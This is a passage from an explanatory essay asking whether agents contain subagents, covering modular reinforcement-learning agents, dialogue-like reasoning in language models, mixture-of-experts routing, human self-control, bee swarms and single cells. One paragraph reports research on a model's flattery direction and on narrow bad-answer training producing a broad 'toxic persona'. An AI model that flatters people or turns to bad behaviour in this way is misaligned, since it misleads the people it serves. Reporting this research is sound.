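Later programs beat this score without giving each object a separate reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports 243,401 points for MuZero, a program that learns a model of the game and plans with it. This shows that a program can become very good at Ms. Pac-Man without a learner for every ghost. But MuZero had far more training, so we can't tell from the scores which design learns more from the same experience.

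### Multiple selves

An animal has a better reason than Ms. Pac-Man to keep its goals separate, because no amount of water makes up for a lack of food. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated a creature that needed four resources, which were concentrated in different corners of a small grid, so it had to keep moving. Its level of each resource started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and had a target of 5.

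One version had a single network, which earned reward by reducing

D = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

where each *d* is the distance of one need from its target. The other version had four networks, each rewarded only for its own need, and chose the action with the highest sum of Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and saw the same information. The researchers chose the discount factor that suited the single network best and used it for both.

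The single network needed a long initial period of random actions to learn well, while the four networks did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the four networks make one another explore. When the network that handles thirst determines the action, the one that handles hunger is exposed to parts of the grid it would never have chosen to visit.

Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, a value neither version had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three needs and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks kept control of them. The formula for D probably explains part of this apparent advantage of multiple selves. Suppose the first three needs are each 1 away from their targets. If the fourth is on target, correcting one of the others reduces D from √3 to √2, a reward of about 0.32. With the fourth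 fixed at 20, its *d* is 15, and the fourth power of that is 50,625. Correcting one of the others then earns only about 0.002, so the single network received almost no reward for eating and drinking. A single network that earned the plain sum of four separate rewards would not have had this problem.

Dulberg and colleagues extended this work in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*. They again compared agents that had a subagent for each need with a single agent that used one overall measure of success. Across a variety of simulated environments, the agents with subagents explored without being told to, adapted better when the world changed, and coped well as the number of needs grew. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes these subagents as learning independently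 and competing only when the agent selects an action.

These agents have parts with distinct goals that affect what the whole does, so they are good evidence that an agent can have subagents and benefit from them. But the parts don't bargain. The hunger network can't save up influence for later or exaggerate hunger to outvote the thirst network.

Other research suggests that some of the benefits of division don't depend on separate goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* describes a network with separate modules for representing the situation, estimating value and choosing actions. It learned more efficiently and generalised better than less divided networks, and its behaviour was closer to that of macaques. Programs that must learn one task after another can also benefit from keeping several sets of Q-values, an approach that *An Arbitration Control for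 an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses. In one such method, the sets share the same goal but differ because they learn from different samples of experience.

### Voices in a language model

Recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, using 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with models from the same families that had no reasoning training. Another language model counted the questions and answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations in the responses.

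The reasoning models produced far more internal dialogue, even after the researchers controlled for text length. Question-and-answer sequences were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 and 46 points more common in QwQ-32B than in their counterparts. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge identified seven perspectives. One kept generating alternatives, while another objected to any idea added to the original.

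To find out whether the conversation helped, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played an arithmetic game. In the game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

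Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 such problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its work more often and abandoned failed attempts more readily. The researchers estimated that these habits accounted for a little over a fifth of the improvement.

Researchers trained a small model on an arithmetic game from scratch, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format, and it still began to question and contradict itself. Models that had first practised on written dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group's accuracy was about 38% and the monologue group's was 28%. In a second family of models, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

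These results are good evidence that an argumentative style helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several agents. Training rewards the answer as a whole, so a voice isn't penalized separately for losing an argument. A novelist can write both sides of a quarrel without containing two people who want different things. The judge's ability to tell voices apart doesn't settle the question either. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates, where it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't measure how often the judge detects a second voice in a monologue.

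During training on the arithmetic game, disagreement increased but reconciliation hardly did. A coalition needs some way to settle disagreements, whereas a model that tries one approach after another until something works doesn't need any compromise between them. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The evidence for subagents would be stronger if a voice kept the same aim from one problem to the next and slanted its arguments to achieve it, as the finance department did when it understated its forecast.

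Research on personas comes somewhat closer to this. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and could make the model more or less flattering by adjusting them. That year, OpenAI researchers trained a model to give bad answers in one narrow field and found that it also began to behave badly in others. They traced much of the change to a feature they called a "toxic persona".

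A persona can have something like aims and can influence behaviour in situations far from the one that brought it out, so it is a better candidate for a subagent than a voice that lasts two sentences. But the experiments mostly show that a model can switch from one character to another. A coalition would require at least two characters to be active at the same time, and the model's answer to depend on the terms they reached.

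### Why an expert is not a negotiator

Wyeth also cited mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of a neural network into many smaller networks called experts. He wrote in early 2025 that they didn't seem worthwhile, and took this as a sign that successful AI doesn't look much like a coalition.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it needs much less computation than an undivided model of the same size. During 2025, Meta's Llama 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2, the largest Qwen3 models and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models all used this design, and Google said its Gemini 2.5 models did too. It is now a standard way to build a leading model, though outsiders can't give an exact share because some companies don't publish their designs.

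This doesn't help Ngo, though, because the experts are not agents. In each divided layer, a small component called a router scores the experts for the current token. The layer runs only those with the highest scores and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer uses the best two. Their weights are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. If their outputs are 2 and −1, the layer passes on

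0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × (−1) = 0.875

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. Each expert outputs a long list of numbers. The next layer's router then chooses from a different set of experts.

DeepSeek-V3 has something that resembles a price. During training, an expert's chance of selection falls if it receives too many tokens and rises if it is idle. Unlike a trader responding to a price, an expert can't work out which tokens are still worth bidding for, refuse a token, or overstate how well it will handle one. Training adjusts all the experts and the routers to improve the same final prediction, so no expert has an objective that could conflict with another's. The name "expert" is also misleading. The developers of Mixtral, an earlier model of this type, looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as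 biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern.

The experts can't be the source of the voices that Kim and colleagues found, either. DeepSeek-V3, the comparison model for DeepSeek-R1, has the same arrangement of experts as R1, but its output rarely contains arguments between voices. Such arguments appear constantly in the output of QwQ-32B, which has no experts.

### People in two minds

The runner who puts her alarm clock across the room was Ngo's kind of evidence for subagents in people. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed a detailed theory of such conflicts in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). It starts from experiments in which people and other animals chose between a smaller reward that came sooner and a larger one that came later. Their choices often fit the formula

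V = A / (1 + *k*D)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and *k* is how impatient the chooser is.

Suppose staying in bed at six is worth 60 to the runner, and a run is worth 110 but only pays off at eight, when she feels good about it. Let *k* be 0.5 per hour:

| When she considers it | Stay in bed | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. the evening before | 60 / 5 = 12.0 | 110 / 6 = 18.3 |
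| 6 a.m. | 60 / 1 = 60.0 | 110 / 2 = 55.0 |

Her preference reverses at 5:36, while she is asleep. If each hour of delay reduced value by a fixed percentage instead, the ratio of the two options' values would stay the same all night and her preference would not reverse.

In Ainslie's account, each reward supports an "interest", a set of habits and arguments that survives because it obtains that reward. The interest in running can't win at six by argument alone, so it acts the evening before and moves the clock. It can also adopt a personal rule that makes today's choice a precedent. If getting up today means getting up for five mornings in a row, running is worth 72.2 in total at six and staying in bed is worth 69.9, so she gets up. The interest in staying in bed then looks for an exception that won't count as a precedent, such as rain.

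The reversal is weak evidence for subagents, because one formula with one value of *k* produces it, and that formula could describe a single agent whose preferences change with time. Moving the clock is better evidence, since it makes sense only as a defence against someone with different preferences. But the woman is defending against herself at six in the morning, and her later self isn't a proper part of her in the way that a finance department is part of a company. Conflict between her earlier and later selves therefore isn't enough to show that either contains subagents.

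Brain scans have not settled whether the human brain contains subagents. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that some brain regions responded especially strongly when people could have money immediately, which suggested separate systems for impatience and patience. Three years later, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in several of the same regions also tracked the value each person placed on delayed money, as one would expect from a single system. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) questions whether the brain reduces everything to one reward signal, citing more recent evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a situation. It also acknowledges that a brain with several drives could still have a single reward, since a fixed formula can combine them. Even if the brain does keep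 several signals apart, that alone would not show that it contains several agents.

Kulveit expects the first AI systems with general human-level ability to be composite, much as a human mind is. A commenter on his essay objected that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a human mind, and that this model is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter granted that a mind can be described this way but thought the description was of little use.

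A direct way to test whether people contain subagents is to see whether a model made of subagents predicts what they do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, had 25 people in virtual reality headsets walk across a room that contained a path, targets and obstacles. They modelled each walker as three modules, one for each type of object. Each module had its own reward and its own rate of discounting distant rewards, and the model chose a direction by adding the modules' values. They compared this with a standard model that had no modules and a fixed discount rate. They fitted the modular model to three of a person's walks under the same instructions, then used it to predict the fourth, where the objects were in new places.

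When people had to follow the path, collect targets and avoid obstacles, the modular model's predictions were wrong by 27.65 degrees on average, and the rival's by 51.09. This doesn't seem to answer the commenter, because the gap was even bigger when people only had to follow the path, with errors of 17.94 and 53.87 degrees. The rival did badly with one instruction as well as with three, so its errors probably had less to do with conflicting goals than with the small amount of data. A single walk gave the models only about 100 decisions to learn from.

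A better result for the modular model came from combining tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the rewards they had estimated when people avoided obstacles or collected targets, and used them to predict the weights for doing both:

| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the two simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

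People apparently carry fairly stable values for targets and obstacles from one task to the next. But a walker with a single utility function made of three terms would do the same, just as the chess engine assigns a value to a rook in every position. The commenter's objection holds for walking across a room, where a model with three agents predicts no more than a model of one agent with three concerns. It is less convincing for the runner, who takes precautions against her own interest in staying in bed. Treating her as two subagents is useful, but nothing in her case suggests that this interest has subagents too.

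### Swarms and single cells

Observers can see the parts of a honeybee swarm directly, without inferring them from the swarm's behaviour. When a colony splits, several hundred scouts look for a new home and report what they find by dancing. Scouts dance longer for better sites, which recruits more scouts to those sites. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm prepares to leave for it.

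In 2012, the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues studied how bee scouts settle a disagreement. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts that visited each box with a different colour of paint. Scouts that danced to advertise a box often received a "stop signal", in which another bee butts the dancer with her head and beeps. A dancer gives up after enough of these signals, which came mainly from scouts that had visited the other box. In the researchers' mathematical model, this mutual interruption kept a swarm from getting stuck between two equally good sites.

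Scouts in a honeybee swarm have the same objective, even though their choice of a nest site looks like a political contest. All of them need a dry, roomy cavity for the same queen, and they differ only in which cavities they have seen. Scouts also dance less after each return trip, even for an excellent site, so they don't hold out for their first choice. The swarm is therefore a clear case of an agent made of agents, if a swarm is an agent at all, but a poor example of a coalition that compromises between different goals.

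Egg-laying is a better example. Worker bees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she gains by laying. She is usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, because the queen mates with many males. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 that workers remove most of the eggs that other workers lay. As a result, nearly all the males in a normal colony are the queen's sons. The workers' shared need for food and shelter doesn't explain this, but the way they restrain one another when their interests conflict does.

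Seeley and colleagues also pointed out that the mutual inhibition among scouts resembles models of how groups of neurons compete when a brain makes a decision. Bees can live and forage as individuals, while a neuron may do no more than pass on signals. If groups of either can produce the same kind of decision, finding mutual inhibition in a brain doesn't show that the brain consists of agents.

Single cells are a test of whether something can be an agent without having agents inside it. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts when something taps it. After many harmless taps it stops reacting, but it still contracts if the tap is harder, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the change. A related species can respond to an irritant by bending away, reversing the beating of its tiny hairs, contracting, or letting go and swimming off. In 2019, Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran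 and Jeremy Gunawardena squirted plastic beads at these cells and confirmed an old report that they tend to use the milder responses first.

Some researchers claim that single cells can also learn to associate one thing with another. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into water containing the single-celled organism *Paramecium*. The cells later gathered around the wire even when it was clean. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted the cells. Samuel Gershman and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2021 and argued that Gelber's work deserved more serious attention.

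Whether this refutes the claim that every agent has subagents depends on whether *Stentor* is an agent and whether any of its parts are subagents. Growing used to a tap may be too simple to count as agency, in which case *Stentor* is more like the storeroom with its rule about planks. Some parts of a cell might also qualify as subagents. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and in yeast some defective ones spread even though they harm the cell. A defender of the universal claim could cite that conflict, but it doesn't explain why *Stentor* ignores a tap. The defender would also have to find agents inside the mitochondria.

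The chess engine is a clearer counterexample to the claim that every agent is made of cooperating subagents, because anyone can read its code. It remains a counterexample no matter how many swarms or simulated creatures have subagents.
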